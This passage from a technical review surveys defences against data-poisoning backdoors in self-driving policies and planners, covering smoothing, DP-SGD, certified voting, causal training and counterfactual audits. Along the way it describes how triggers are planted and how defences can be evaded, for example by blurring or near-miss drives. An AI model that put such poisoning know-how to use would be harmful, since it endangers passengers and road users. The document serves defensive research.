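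Keeping only the safe drives did not filter out poisoned data in tests by Chen and colleagues, because the poisoned drives also had a low safety cost. A policy trained by behaviour cloning on only the low-cost drives failed on 71 to 92% of drives with the trigger, depending on the map. A learning method with built-in safety constraints failed on 65 to 73%. Even without an attack, that method earned a reward of only 290 on the easiest map, compared with 388 for the standard method, COptiDICE.

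Trajectory smoothing keeps every drive but replaces each recorded steering and throttle value with a weighted average of that value and its two neighbours, to blur sudden changes. The results depended on what the attacker wanted the car to do. The table gives the share of triggered drives on which the car failed to reach its destination.

| Attacker's target | No defence | Smoothing | DP-SGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
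| Sudden braking | 1.00 | 0.21–0.31 | 1.00 |
| Sudden left turn | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

(DP-SGD is a change to the training algorithm, explained below.) Chen and colleagues suggest that a turn involves both steering and speed, which smoothing may not handle well. There may be a simpler reason too. In this invented example, the target action lasts for one time step and smoothing takes a plain average of three values:

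| Control | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Throttle, recorded | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Throttle, smoothed | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Steering, recorded | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Steering, smoothed | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

Smoothing removes the braking because the neighbouring steps of acceleration cancel it. It spreads the steering over more steps without changing the total, so the car still ends up pointing away from its lane, which on a road is enough to end the drive. If the attacker held either action for many steps, smoothing would change only its beginning and end.

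Smoothing would weaken a genuine emergency stop in the same way, so the clean performance of the smoothed policies is important. Chen and colleagues don't report it in their main results or the appendix, so it is unclear how many of the remaining failures come from the backdoor and how many from a policy that has learned to brake too gently.

### Limiting the pull of each example

Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps. In each step, every example in a batch contributes a gradient, which is the change in the weights that would reduce the error on that example. DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent) was designed to protect the privacy of people in a dataset, by making sure that no single record has much effect on the result. With $B$ examples in the batch, the update follows

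$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \text{noise}\right)$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient from example $i$. The algorithm shrinks any gradient longer than the threshold $C$ to length $C$, then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients. The output is an ordinary policy, trained on all the data. A poisoned example with a very large gradient would lose most of its influence on the weights.

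Chen and colleagues set $C$ to 4.0 and the standard deviation of the noise to 0.25. The cars earned slightly more reward before crashing, but the failure rate stayed at 1.00 for both target actions on all three maps. According to Chen and colleagues, poisoned examples don't produce unusually large gradients, so the algorithm has little to clip. Clipping also doesn't limit the combined effect of many poisoned examples. If a tenth of the examples teach the policy to turn left when two cars pass, and no other examples contain that manoeuvre, their small gradients add up over thousands of steps and nothing counteracts them.

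Pourkeshavarz and colleagues found much the same with their attack on trajectory prediction. They counted an attack as successful when the trigger raised the forecast error by more than 1 metre compared with a clean model, roughly the distance a car can drift without leaving its lane. A clean forecast counted as correct if its error had grown by less than half a metre. On Argoverse, a large set of recorded traffic scenes, clipping and noise had these effects on two prediction networks:

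| Network | Attack success, before → after | Correct clean forecasts, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HiVT | 91.1% → 88.5% | 95.3% → 93.3% |
| MMTransformer | 78.6% → 74.0% | 84.2% → 81.6% |

These are the best results they obtained with the defence. They count both falls as gains for the defender, since a drop in clean accuracy makes the attack easier to notice. For a passenger, however, that drop is purely a disadvantage, and for HiVT it is nearly as large as the benefit.

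### Training many policies and letting them vote

The defences described above have no guarantee, and an attacker who knows about them can look for a way around them. Certified defences come with a proof that no attack below a certain size can change the outcome, whatever the trigger looks like. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first such method that could be computed in practice for offline reinforcement learning, and tested it in three environments, including a highway simulator.

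The method sorts the recorded drives into separate groups, using a fixed rule that depends only on each drive's content, and trains one sub-policy on each group. On the road, the sub-policies vote, and the car takes the action with the most votes. An added drive lands in one group, so it can corrupt only one sub-policy. Replacing a drive counts as two changes, because it removes the original from one group and may add the altered version to another.

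Suppose 50 sub-policies vote, and 33 choose to brake, 14 to keep going and 3 to change lane. Each corrupted sub-policy can take a vote away from braking and give it to keeping going, which closes the gap by two. After nine corruptions, braking still wins by 24 votes to 23. A tenth would reverse the result. In general, if action $a$ wins with $n_a$ votes, the number of changes the vote can tolerate is

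$$\bar{K} = \left\lfloor \frac{n_a - \max_{a' \neq a}\left(n_{a'} + \mathbf{1}[a' < a]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[a' < a]$ equals 1 if the rival action would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The floor brackets mean rounding down. In the example, $\bar{K}$ is 9 whichever action would win a tie.

A defender can use this without a clean dataset. If the votes come from possibly poisoned data and the margin tolerates nine changes, a clean version of the data that differs by at most nine changes would have produced the same action. This also holds in scenes with the trigger, because the formula depends only on the votes.

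Wu and colleagues also tried adding up the sub-policies' votes from several recent moments. In their example, six sub-policies are tied three to three at the present moment, so a single corruption could change the action. Over the last seven moments, the count is 36 to 6, and the decision can withstand two corruptions. The method assumes that the right action usually stays the same from one moment to the next.

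The highway task works differently. With the plain vote, the car changed its action at more than half of all time steps. The table shows results for 50 sub-policies trained with DQN, a standard algorithm. The reward is for a 30-step drive with no poisoning, and the last column is the average $\bar{K}$ over a drive.

| Policy | Clean reward | Changes tolerated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One policy trained on all the data | 28.9 | no guarantee |
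| Vote at each step | 29.1 | 7.2 |
| Vote over the last 4 steps | 13.4 | 6.3 |
| Vote over a flexible window of up to 5 steps | 22.5 | 6.3 |

On this task, the plain vote doesn't reduce the reward, while adding up votes over time reduces it by up to half and also weakens the guarantee. In the video game Breakout, however, the plain vote lowered the average score from 98 to 60, although the scores varied widely.

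The method is slow to run. In another game, Freeway, a single policy took 2.5 seconds to play an episode, while the 50 sub-policies with the flexible window took 79 seconds. Wu and colleagues didn't time the highway task.

The guarantee also covers few changes to the data. Even a unanimous vote of 50 sub-policies tolerates at most 25. Wu and colleagues report that the guarantee tolerates changes to at most 0.02% of the data for Freeway, whose dataset holds about 122,000 recorded games, and 0.01% for Breakout. If 10% of the drives were poisoned, as in Chen and colleagues' attack, nearly every group would contain about the same proportion of poisoned drives, so most of the sub-policies would probably learn the backdoor and vote for it.

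An average of about seven changes also hides what Wu and colleagues call "bottleneck states", in which the sub-policies disagree and a few corruptions can change the decision. These may well be the dangerous moments in driving, and an attacker could wait for one, as in the Car Racing experiment.

Rare events, such as a child running into the road, are a weak point here too. If 20 drives in the dataset contain such an event, they can reach at most 20 of the 50 groups. At least 30 sub-policies will then have no examples of it in their training data, and they could outvote the rest. The certificate guarantees only that poisoning won't change the action, so it might certify a wrong one, such as continuing to drive toward the child.

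Wu and colleagues can also certify a whole drive. Starting from a fixed situation, their algorithm follows every action that an attacker of a given strength could cause at each step, and reports the lowest reward among the resulting sequences. This requires a short list of possible actions and an environment that always responds to them in the same way, but real cars have continuous steering and other drivers are unpredictable.

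### Guarantees for continuous steering

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, removed both restrictions by going back to training with clipped gradients and noise. If $J(\pi)$ is the average reward of a policy trained on clean data, and $J(\tilde{\pi})$ that of a policy trained on poisoned data, they prove that

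$$J(\tilde{\pi}) \geq e^{-\epsilon}\left(J(\pi) - b\,\delta\right)$$

The reward must lie between 0 and $b$. The numbers $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ measure how much the training result can depend on the altered records. More noise makes them smaller, and a larger attack makes them bigger. Suppose $b$ is 40, the clean policy earns 28, $\epsilon$ is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.001. The poisoned policy must then earn at least $0.607 \times (28 - 0.04)$, or about 17.

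Liu and colleagues report that, in their experiments, the guaranteed reward stayed above half of the original with up to 7% of the training data poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. Attackers use rates close to 7% in experiments. But a policy that keeps half of its average reward could still crash on many of its drives. Liu and colleagues also certify individual actions, which matters more at critical moments.

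The same kind of training failed against Chen and colleagues' attack, but this is consistent with the guarantee. The noise was small compared with the clipping threshold and the attack was large, so $\epsilon$ would probably have been enormous and the guaranteed reward close to zero. Adding enough noise to give a useful guarantee could also make the policy drive worse, so a certified share of the clean reward means little unless the clean reward is also known.

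Another approach tracks every policy the attacker could have produced. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) starts with a description of everything the attacker may change. At each training step, it computes a range that must contain each weight of the network, and it uses these ranges to calculate the worst possible output. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) applied this kind of bound to a network that predicts steering angles from camera images in recordings released by the company Udacity. The researchers first trained the network on five videos assumed to be clean. They then retrained only its last layers on a sixth video with difficult lighting, in which an attacker might have altered some of the recorded angles.

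The retraining improved the predictions on the new video. The guaranteed error grew with the number of frames the attacker might have altered, and it was very sensitive to how far the attacker could change each steering angle. That is a serious limit for backdoors, since an attacker who wants a sharp left turn needs a large change in the angle. The test also assumed that the images were untouched, so the guarantee does not cover clean-label attacks.

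The guaranteed error may grow partly because of the method rather than the attack, since ranges calculated step by step tend to become wider than necessary. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) instead aims for exact answers by treating certification as an optimisation problem. Exact methods like this are usually very slow for large networks, such as those used in driving policies.

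## Training policies to ignore spurious causes

Causal training tries to make a policy ignore features that merely accompany an action. It keeps all the training examples, whereas filtering and clipping act on the examples themselves. In driving, most of this work addresses accidental shortcuts. Researchers have also used causal training against attackers, but so far only on image classifiers.

### An imitator that copies the brake light

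Suppose a network learns to drive from images that show both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Braking lasts for many frames, so the light is on in nearly all the frames where the driver is braking, and the network can predict the action from the light without using the road. When the network drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it fails to start braking. It would drive better if it were trained with the dashboard covered.

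The example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019). Causal confusion means that an imitator mistakes something correlated with the expert's action for its cause. Here the true cause is the hazard on the road. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats this hazard as a hidden confounder that causes both the braking and the light.

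Testing on more recordings doesn't expose the mistake, because the light and the braking occur together there too. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V that compared a policy given the car's past positions with one that wasn't. The policy with the history predicted unseen recordings better, but it drove worse. It needed 2.9 interventions on average, compared with 1.3 for the other policy, and had 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4.

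Their remedy starts by describing each scene as $n$ separate factors, $X_1, \dots, X_n$. Any of these may or may not be a cause of the expert's action, which gives $2^n$ possible causal graphs. A list $G$ of ones and zeros records which factors a graph includes. One network learns a policy for every graph at once:

$$\pi_G(X) = f([X \odot G,\; G])$$

The product $X \odot G$ sets the excluded factors to zero, and the network also receives $G$, so it can distinguish an excluded factor from one whose value is zero. Training uses a new random $G$ each time.

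The recordings can't show which graph is right, so the next step is an intervention. One method queries the expert in situations where the policies for different graphs disagree most, and favours the graphs whose policies match the expert's answers. The other needs no expert. It runs policies with different graphs and uses linear regression on the total reward of each run to estimate how much each factor adds. It has to estimate factors one by one because 30 factors already allow more than a billion graphs.

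De Haan and colleagues tested this on two simple control tasks and three Atari games, after adding the previous action to the policy's input. In the games, this action appeared as a small number on the screen. On the control tasks, a few dozen trial runs were enough to identify the true causes. In two of the three games, the method matched a policy that had never seen the number. Asking the expert failed on the games. The method also requires the factors to be separate, and performance fell when the researchers deliberately mixed them. They had not yet tried it on realistic driving.

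A backdoor would probably survive this procedure. The brake light is present on every drive, so a policy that relies on it soon does badly. But if the trigger never appears in the trial runs, policies that use it earn the same reward as policies that ignore it, and the regression cannot distinguish between them. A developer could drop every factor with no measured benefit, but this would remove level-crossing barriers as well as the trigger if no barrier appeared in the trial runs.

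Later methods are simpler because they target a known shortcut. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals only with policies that repeat their previous action, and needs no trial runs. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each form of causal confusion has so far needed either its own fix, which hasn't been shown to work on other forms, or repeated queries to an expert, which are a general remedy but a burdensome one. This is discouraging for defenders, who don't know what the trigger is.

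### Hiding the shortcut during training

The best-known shortcut in learned driving is to rely on the car's own motion. A car going straight at 50 km/h will usually still be doing so a second later, so a planner can predict most recordings by continuing the current movement. *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. The planners received a map and the positions of other road users instead of camera images. The open-loop score below compares their plans with what the human driver did. The closed-loop score rates how a planner drives during 15 seconds in a simulator, where it has to deal with the results of its own decisions. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

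| What the planner knows about its own car | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Past motion | 90.3 | 61.0 |
| Position and heading only | 81.1 | 86.0 |
| Also speed, acceleration and steering angle | 88.6 | 83.2 |
| The same, randomly hidden during training | 87.1 | 86.5 |

The planner that matched the recordings most closely was the worst at driving. Even without past motion as an input, the planner could misuse the steering angle. When the researchers raised the reported angle from 0.15 to 0.5 radians during a left turn, the planned path left the road.

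The last row is their remedy, which they built into a planner called PlanTF. During training, PlanTF randomly hides the speed, acceleration and steering angle, so the network has to learn to plan without them. At test time it can use them all. This improved closed-loop driving by about 3 points and lowered the open-loop score, which matters less, by about 1.5 points.

*PLUTO* (Cheng, Chen and Chen, 2024) also alters the surrounding traffic, deleting or inserting road users to make extra copies of a training scene. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (2025) explains that the recorded action still fits the positive copies but is meant to conflict with the negative ones. The network learns to give a scene a representation similar to those of its positive copies and different from those of its negative copies. Deleting the leading car, for example, discourages a planner from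 simply copying the car ahead. *AlignDrive* (2026) objects that these changes mainly affect how the network perceives a scene and influence the plan only indirectly.

Deleting objects during training gives limited protection against a trigger. Suppose 100 frames show a trigger car followed by a swerve, and training deletes the car half of the time. The network then trains on about 50 frames in which a swerve follows the car and 50 in which the swerve has no visible cause. Every remaining example with the car still includes a swerve, so the link is as consistent as before, though there are fewer examples of it. This agrees with Messaoud and colleagues' tests, in which masking failed at the higher poisoning rate.

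Tang, Feng and colleagues argue in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* that such remedies only adjust a planner's inputs. In their view, planners "drive by inertia" because many designs mix the car's own motion into the camera features early, which lets the planner plan without interpreting the scene. Their planner, AdaptiveAD, has one branch that interprets the scene without information about the car's motion and another that relies mainly on that motion. A final module combines the two branches' proposals according to the situation. On nuScenes, AdaptiveAD's paths were on average 0.47 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.61 metres for VAD, the planner that represents road users as vectors. Its collision rate was 0.12%, compared with 0.28% for VAD.

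Those are open-loop figures, and nuScenes is a weak test for this shortcut. *Driving on Memory* (2026) notes that a simple planner without camera input, given only the car's own motion and a navigation command, scored competitively there. The same kind of planner failed on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulator where less of the driving is straight. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) lists copying the previous action and relying on the car's own motion among the shortcuts that learned planners still pick up.

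### CausalVAD: subtracting the context

Hiding an input at random sometimes removes information the planner needs. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove only the part of each input that comes from the surrounding context. In one of its examples, other cars in the training data brake mostly at junctions, so the planner may learn to slow down at every junction, even an empty one, and may react too slowly when a car brakes elsewhere.

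The method begins by running an ordinary trained copy of VAD once through the whole training set. The researchers collect the vectors it produces for objects, map elements and moving road users, and cluster each kind separately. The centre of each cluster becomes a prototype, meant to represent one typical context. The dictionary has 10 prototypes for objects, 3 for the map and 6 for moving road users.

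They then train a new planner from scratch, with extra modules that use the dictionary. For a vector $S$, such a module works out which part of it the prototypes could have predicted, $C$, and subtracts some of that part:

$$S_{\text{clean}} = S - g \odot C$$

The gate $g$ is a list of learned numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much to remove from each component. Before planning, the network cleans the vectors of moving road users using the map prototypes, and the map vectors using the road-user prototypes. In the junction example, this should remove the part of "that car is braking" that the planner could have predicted from the junction alone. A similar module corrects the scores that the network uses to classify objects. The dictionary stays fixed because training could otherwise shrink the prototypes to nothing, which would disable the correction.

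The table compares the planner with VAD-tiny, the small version of VAD that it builds on. Path error is the average distance from the human driver's path over three seconds. The collision rate comes from checking the plans against recorded traffic.

| Test on nuScenes | Path error, VAD-tiny → CausalVAD | Collision rate, VAD-tiny → CausalVAD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All scenes | 0.74 → 0.54 m | 0.44 → 0.11% |
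| Turns only | 1.07 → 0.69 m | 0.29 → 0.19% |
| Car's speed reported as zero | 6.94 → 4.80 m | 4.02 → 1.20% |
| Speed reported as 100 m/s | 18.31 → 6.01 m | 11.62 → 5.19% |
| Heavy noise on road-user vectors | 0.98 → 0.63 m | 1.87 → 0.38% |
| Heavy noise on map vectors | 2.35 → 0.86 m | 2.37 → 0.49% |

About 75% of nuScenes scenes are straight driving, so a planner can learn to go straight by default. Comparing its error on turns and on straight roads tests for this bias. VAD-tiny's error was 0.32 metres larger on turns, and CausalVAD reduced that gap to 0.14 metres.

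The tests with a false speed are less clear. Setting the speed to zero added 6.2 metres to VAD-tiny's error and 4.3 metres to CausalVAD's. CausalVAD was less sensitive, but both errors rose to about nine times their normal levels. A planner has good reasons to use its speed, so some of that sensitivity is appropriate. Tang and colleagues present the noise tests as evidence that the method cuts spurious links, but a planner that ignored other traffic altogether would also be unaffected by noise in the road-user vectors.

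In closed-loop driving on Bench2Drive, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 19.4%, while the best planner in the comparison reached 48.6%. The extra modules add 6 milliseconds to each plan and don't harm object detection, so the method appears to barely reduce clean performance.

The method only approximates confounder adjustment, using the 19 prototypes in place of the unknown confounder. The supplement to *CausalVAD* calls it a "tractable approximation" and says it does not prove causal identifiability, meaning that the data determine the true causal effect. The method also assumes that the network's internal representation is the sum of a causal part and a part due to context.

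Even with that assumption, the derivation has a gap. The supplement approximates the adjusted prediction by the causal part plus the average context part, and then gives the same sum for the output of an ordinary trained model. Taken literally, this means an ordinary model would need no correction. The modules also subtract a context part that differs from one vector to the next, whereas the formula uses the average. The better results on turns are evidence that the subtraction helps with data bias, but they don't show that it computes what Pearl's formula would.

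### Letting one model learn the trigger

Zhang and colleagues' "causality-inspired backdoor defense" (CBD) works without looking for the examples that the attacker altered. It deliberately trains one model to learn the backdoor, then trains a second model to differ from the first.

The first model trains on the poisoned images for only about five passes. Networks usually learn a trigger faster than they learn what a cat looks like, so by then its error on poisoned images is close to zero, while it is still making mistakes on clean ones. Its weights then stay fixed. The second model, the one the defender will keep, aims to minimise

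$$L = \beta\, I(Z; X) - I(Z; Y) + I(Z; R)$$

Here $X$ is the image, $Y$ its label, $Z$ the second model's internal representation and $R$ the first model's. The mutual information $I(\cdot\,;\cdot)$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term discourages the second model from storing details of the image, and $\beta$ sets how strongly. The second term rewards it for keeping information that predicts the label. The third penalises any information $Z$ shares with $R$, which should contain the trigger.

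Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a large network, so CBD uses substitutes. For the third term, a further network tries to tell whether a pair of representations came from the same image or from two different ones, and the second model learns to make that impossible. For the second term, CBD uses the ordinary classification error but weights each image by

$$w(x) = \frac{\ell_1(x)}{\ell_1(x) + \ell_2(x)}$$

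where $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the errors of the first and second models. If a poisoned image has errors of 0.02 and 1.98, its weight is 0.01, and the second model hardly learns from it. A clean image with errors of 1.5 and 0.5 has a weight of 0.75.

Zhang and colleagues tested CBD against six attacks, with 10% of the training images poisoned. The attack success rate is the share of triggered images that the model assigned to the attacker's class, leaving out images that belonged there anyway. These are averages over the attacks they ran on each dataset:

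| Images | Attack success, no defence → CBD | Clean accuracy, no defence → CBD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 99.7% → 1.6% | 85.1% → 87.0% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 99.7% → 1.8% | 96.3% → 95.2% |
| Part of ImageNet | 99.6% → 0.9% | 85.7% → 87.9% |

On unpoisoned data, CBD lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points, with the largest loss on traffic signs. Training took 11 to 17% longer. On CIFAR-10, the defence remained effective at poisoning rates from 1% to 50%, although one attack still succeeded almost 9% of the time at the 50% rate. CBD was less effective against triggers that the first model finds harder to learn, such as a slight warping of the whole image. On traffic signs, a clean-label attack that blends a wave pattern into the background still succeeded 5.4% of the time.

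Hu and colleagues ran CBD as a baseline in *Mind Control through Causal Inference* and got much worse results than the original experiments did. Attacks succeeded on average 30.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 48.2% on part of ImageNet, and clean accuracy fell to 76.7% and 55.9%, respectively. An attack that blended its trigger into the whole image succeeded 97% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 2% in the original experiments.

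The two groups used different networks and partly different attacks, and researchers may tune a rival method less carefully than their own. But CBD's design also seems fragile. If the first model stops training too early, it hasn't learned the trigger. If it continues too long, it also learns the real features, which the second model then has to avoid. Zhang and colleagues chose the stopping point by checking accuracy on held-out training data, which is also poisoned.

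### Telling the model which images were attacked

Hu and colleagues' own method applies their theoretical result by training a single model on two inputs, the image and an indicator of whether someone attacked it. The defender doesn't know which images were attacked, so the method replaces the indicator with the image's frequency spectrum, which measures how much of the image is broad shapes and how much is fine detail. Many digital triggers leave unusual fine detail. A large network processes the image, a much smaller one processes the spectrum, and the classifier uses both outputs. During training, the small network tends to learn the trigger, because poisoned images are easy to recognise from their spectra, while the large network learns the actual content. When the model is in use, the defender always gives the small network the spectrum of a known clean image instead of the camera image's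 spectrum, so the model treats every input as clean.

This requires only one clean image, whereas many defences need a clean dataset. The results below are averages over six attacks, using the spectrum of a single random clean image. The recovery rate is the share of triggered images that the model labelled correctly.

| Images | Attack success, no defence → defended | Clean accuracy, no defence → defended | Recovery rate |
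| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.5% → 3.1% | 87.3% → 84.7% | 81.4% |
| Part of ImageNet | 90.6% → 2.6% | 71.6% → 69.9% | 67.3% |

Recovery is a more relevant measure than attack success rate for a car, because a car can stop responding to the trigger and still crash. The two measures can differ widely. For one ImageNet attack that uses a different trigger for every image, the attack success rate fell to 0.8%, but the model recovered the correct label for only 38% of the triggered images.

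The researchers also paired clean images with the spectrum of a poisoned one. For most attacks, the model then put nearly every clean image in the attacker's class, which is good evidence that the small network had learned the trigger. For one of the six attacks, however, the model still classified 62% of the clean images correctly, so the separation was probably incomplete.

An attacker who knows about the defence could blur the poisoned images to remove fine detail. With three kinds of blurring, the attack success rate stayed at about 5% or below, but the recovery rate fell from 85% to between 63% and 76%. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes triggers with high-frequency components and suggest looking for a more general indicator. Roadside triggers may not have these components. A red balloon filmed by a car's camera probably has much the same spectrum as any other smooth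 object, and a trigger made up of two overtaking cars looks like ordinary traffic.

### Would causal training remove a planted trigger?

CausalVAD's tests include no planted trigger, and there appears to be no published test of PlanTF, PLUTO or AdaptiveAD against one. It is therefore unknown whether any of these methods removes a backdoor from a driving policy. The discussion below is inferred from how they work.

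Hiding the car's speed and steering during training could weaken a trigger based on a particular speed or steering angle. It would not weaken a visual trigger such as a sticker, which reaches the policy through the camera. AdaptiveAD has the same limitation, and could even make a visual trigger more effective, since it makes the planner rely more on the scene.

CausalVAD has a better chance, because its dictionary comes from the data and nobody has to name the shortcut in advance. But 19 prototypes can describe only common contexts. Clustering places centres so that the average squared distance from each vector to its nearest centre is small. If half of the vectors lie 1 unit from their nearest centre, they add 0.5 to that average. Triggered vectors making up 1% of the data would have to lie about 7 units away to add as much, since $0.01 \times 7^2 \approx 0.5$. A group closer than that will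 probably end up in the cluster of an ordinary context. If 1% of the frames are poisoned, triggered vectors make up less than 1% of the data, because each frame contains many objects.

A larger dictionary might help, but when Tang and colleagues increased it from 19 to 35 prototypes, the path error and collision rate rose slightly. The first copy of VAD would have learned the backdoor, so it might place triggered objects far from all others and give them a prototype, unless the attacker had prevented that separation.

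Even if the trigger gets a prototype, the gate that decides how much of it to subtract still learns from the same recorded actions as the rest of the planner. Keeping the trigger makes the attacker's action easier to predict on poisoned frames, so training favors subtracting less of it. Training favors keeping natural biases for the same reason, but unlike a trigger that always appears with the attacker's action, they also cause wrong predictions in many frames, such as the turns in a dataset full of straight driving.

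A deliberate trigger can also be common. The animal billboards beside the traffic lights were an everyday sight at their junctions. If billboards stood at most of the lights in the training data, CausalVAD might well give them a prototype and subtract part of their influence. A trigger made of two cars overtaking at once is harder to handle, because each car is ordinary on its own and the dictionary contains prototypes only for single vectors, not combinations.

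CBD and Hu and colleagues' method suit rare triggers better, because they rely on the trigger being easy to learn or easy to see in the spectrum, not on its being common. Adapting CBD to driving raises a different problem. A driving network probably learns first to continue straight at the current speed, so the first model would learn that habit along with any trigger, and the second model would avoid both. That might reduce driving by inertia, but it could also discard speed information that the planner needs. Frames of a level-crossing barrier, where every driver brakes, might be as quick to learn as frames with a sticker, in which case CBD would give them less weight too.

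An attacker can also make the trigger slower to learn. Zhang and colleagues did this by adding faint noise to the poisoned images, but the attack still succeeded only 4.3% of the time. Chen and colleagues' near-miss drives could be more effective, because they force the network to learn that only two cars at once predict the swerve. If the first model stops training before it learns that distinction, it gives the second model no trigger to avoid.

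CausalVAD has not been tested on poisoned data, but the experiment would not be especially expensive, since Tang and colleagues trained the model on eight consumer graphics cards and nuScenes is public. Someone could add a roadside object to 1% of the frames and pair it with a sharp turn, build the dictionary from the poisoned data, and compare CausalVAD's paths with VAD-tiny's when the object is present. Repeating this at higher poisoning rates would show how common a trigger has to be before the dictionary captures it.

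## Counterfactual audits of a trained planner

A developer who can't retrain a policy can still test what it relies on. The developer removes one object from a scene, keeps everything else the same and reruns the planner. If the path hardly changes, the planner wasn't relying on that object. If the path changes a lot, the developer has to decide whether the planner had good reason to respond to the object. Researchers call these tests counterfactual because they show what the planner would have done in a scene that never occurred.

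In planners such as VAD and SparseDrive, the auditor can blank one entry in the planner's internal list of road users. For a planner that works directly from camera images, the auditor has to edit the images.

### Scoring each object

CADET, by Guo and colleagues, audits planners that keep a list. Unlike CausalVAD, it needs no retraining. It first measures the influence of each object $i$:

$$r_i = \lVert f(Q, e) - f_{\setminus i}(Q, e) \rVert, \qquad I_i = \frac{r_i}{\max_j r_j}$$

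Here $f(Q, e)$ is the path planned from the list $Q$ and the car's own state $e$, and $f_{\setminus i}$ is the path planned with entry $i$ blanked. Dividing the change in path for entry $i$ by the largest change in the frame gives an influence $I_i$ between 0 and 1.

High influence isn't suspicious in itself, since a planner should react strongly to a car braking ahead. CADET therefore also calculates how plausible it is that the object could physically affect the car:

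$$\rho_i = c_i \cdot \max(\pi_i, \tau_i) \cdot \omega_i, \qquad \tau_i = \mathrm{clip}\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TTC}_i}{T_{\max}},\, 0,\, 1\right)$$

The detector's confidence in the object is $c_i$. The overlap $\pi_i$ measures how far the object, or its predicted movement, intrudes on the corridor the car can drive in. The urgency $\tau_i$ rises as the time to collision, $\mathrm{TTC}_i$, falls, and is zero for objects not on course to hit the car. The class weight $\omega_i$ is higher for vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians. Poisoned actions don't affect any of these four terms.

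The last ingredient is the dispersion $\sigma_i$, which measures how much an object's influence varies between kinds of weather, road and time of day. The score combines all three, with $\lambda$ setting the weight of the dispersion:

$$\mathrm{PCR}_i = I_i\,(1 - \rho_i)\,(1 + \lambda\sigma_i)$$

A gate then sets the score to zero for any object with a plausibility of 0.6 or more. CADET masks every object that scores above 0.5 by blanking its entry, then reruns the planner.

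Suppose a roadside object has an influence of 0.8, a plausibility of 0.05 and a dispersion of 0.2, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. It scores $0.8 \times 0.95 \times 1.1 \approx 0.84$, so CADET masks it. An overtaking car with an influence of 0.9 and a plausibility of 0.7 scores 0 because its plausibility is above the gate, so it stays in the plan.

CADET can flag a physically plausible object that is poorly detected, because the formula treats such an object as implausible. Guo and colleagues say the gate guarantees that this never happens. For example, the detector might report a pedestrian in the car's path at dusk with a confidence of 0.3. With full overlap and a class weight of 1, the pedestrian's plausibility is 0.3. If the planner is braking mainly for this pedestrian, the influence is 1 and the score is at least 0.7, so CADET would mask the pedestrian.

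A pedestrian standing still at the kerb is another problem. The overlap and the urgency are both zero, so the product is zero whatever the class weight. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) calls such a road user "dormant", meaning someone who doesn't constrain the car now but could within half a second. It distinguishes dormant road users from distractors, which have no plausible way of affecting the car. CADET's formula doesn't make that distinction, so it could remove a planner's sensible caution near a crossing.

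### CADET's results

Real recordings don't show which objects a planner relies on wrongly. Guo and colleagues therefore generated 400 simple scenes and wrote a mock planner with two deliberate faults. It brakes for real hazards, but also for mailboxes in all conditions and for billboards in sunshine. The table shows how well four rules found the spurious objects, meaning those that caused the faulty braking. Precision is the share of flagged objects that were spurious, recall is the share of spurious objects that were flagged, and F1 combines the two.

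| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High influence | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Low plausibility | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| Influence that varies between environments | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| CADET | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Flagging objects by influence alone would also catch genuine hazards, while using only low plausibility would flag every tree. The mailbox is the closest thing to a trigger in this audit because the planner reacts to it in every environment. A rule based on variation between environments can't detect it, since the reaction is present in all of them.

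The benchmark suits CADET well because the plausibility formula measures whether objects are off the road, and mailboxes and billboards almost always are. The mock planner is also a set of hand-written rules, not a network trained on poisoned data. When it relied only weakly on its shortcuts, CADET's F1 fell to 0.61.

Guo and colleagues then audited SparseDrive, a trained planner, on 81 frames from nuScenes with about 50 detected objects each. On average, removing an object above the gate changed the path 9.5 times as much as removing one with a plausibility below 0.2. But removing the most influential implausible object in each frame changed the path about as much as removing an average plausible one. They take this as evidence that SparseDrive sometimes relies heavily on irrelevant objects. Comparing a maximum with an average is a little unfair, though, because the largest of several dozen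 small, noisy values can be well above their mean.

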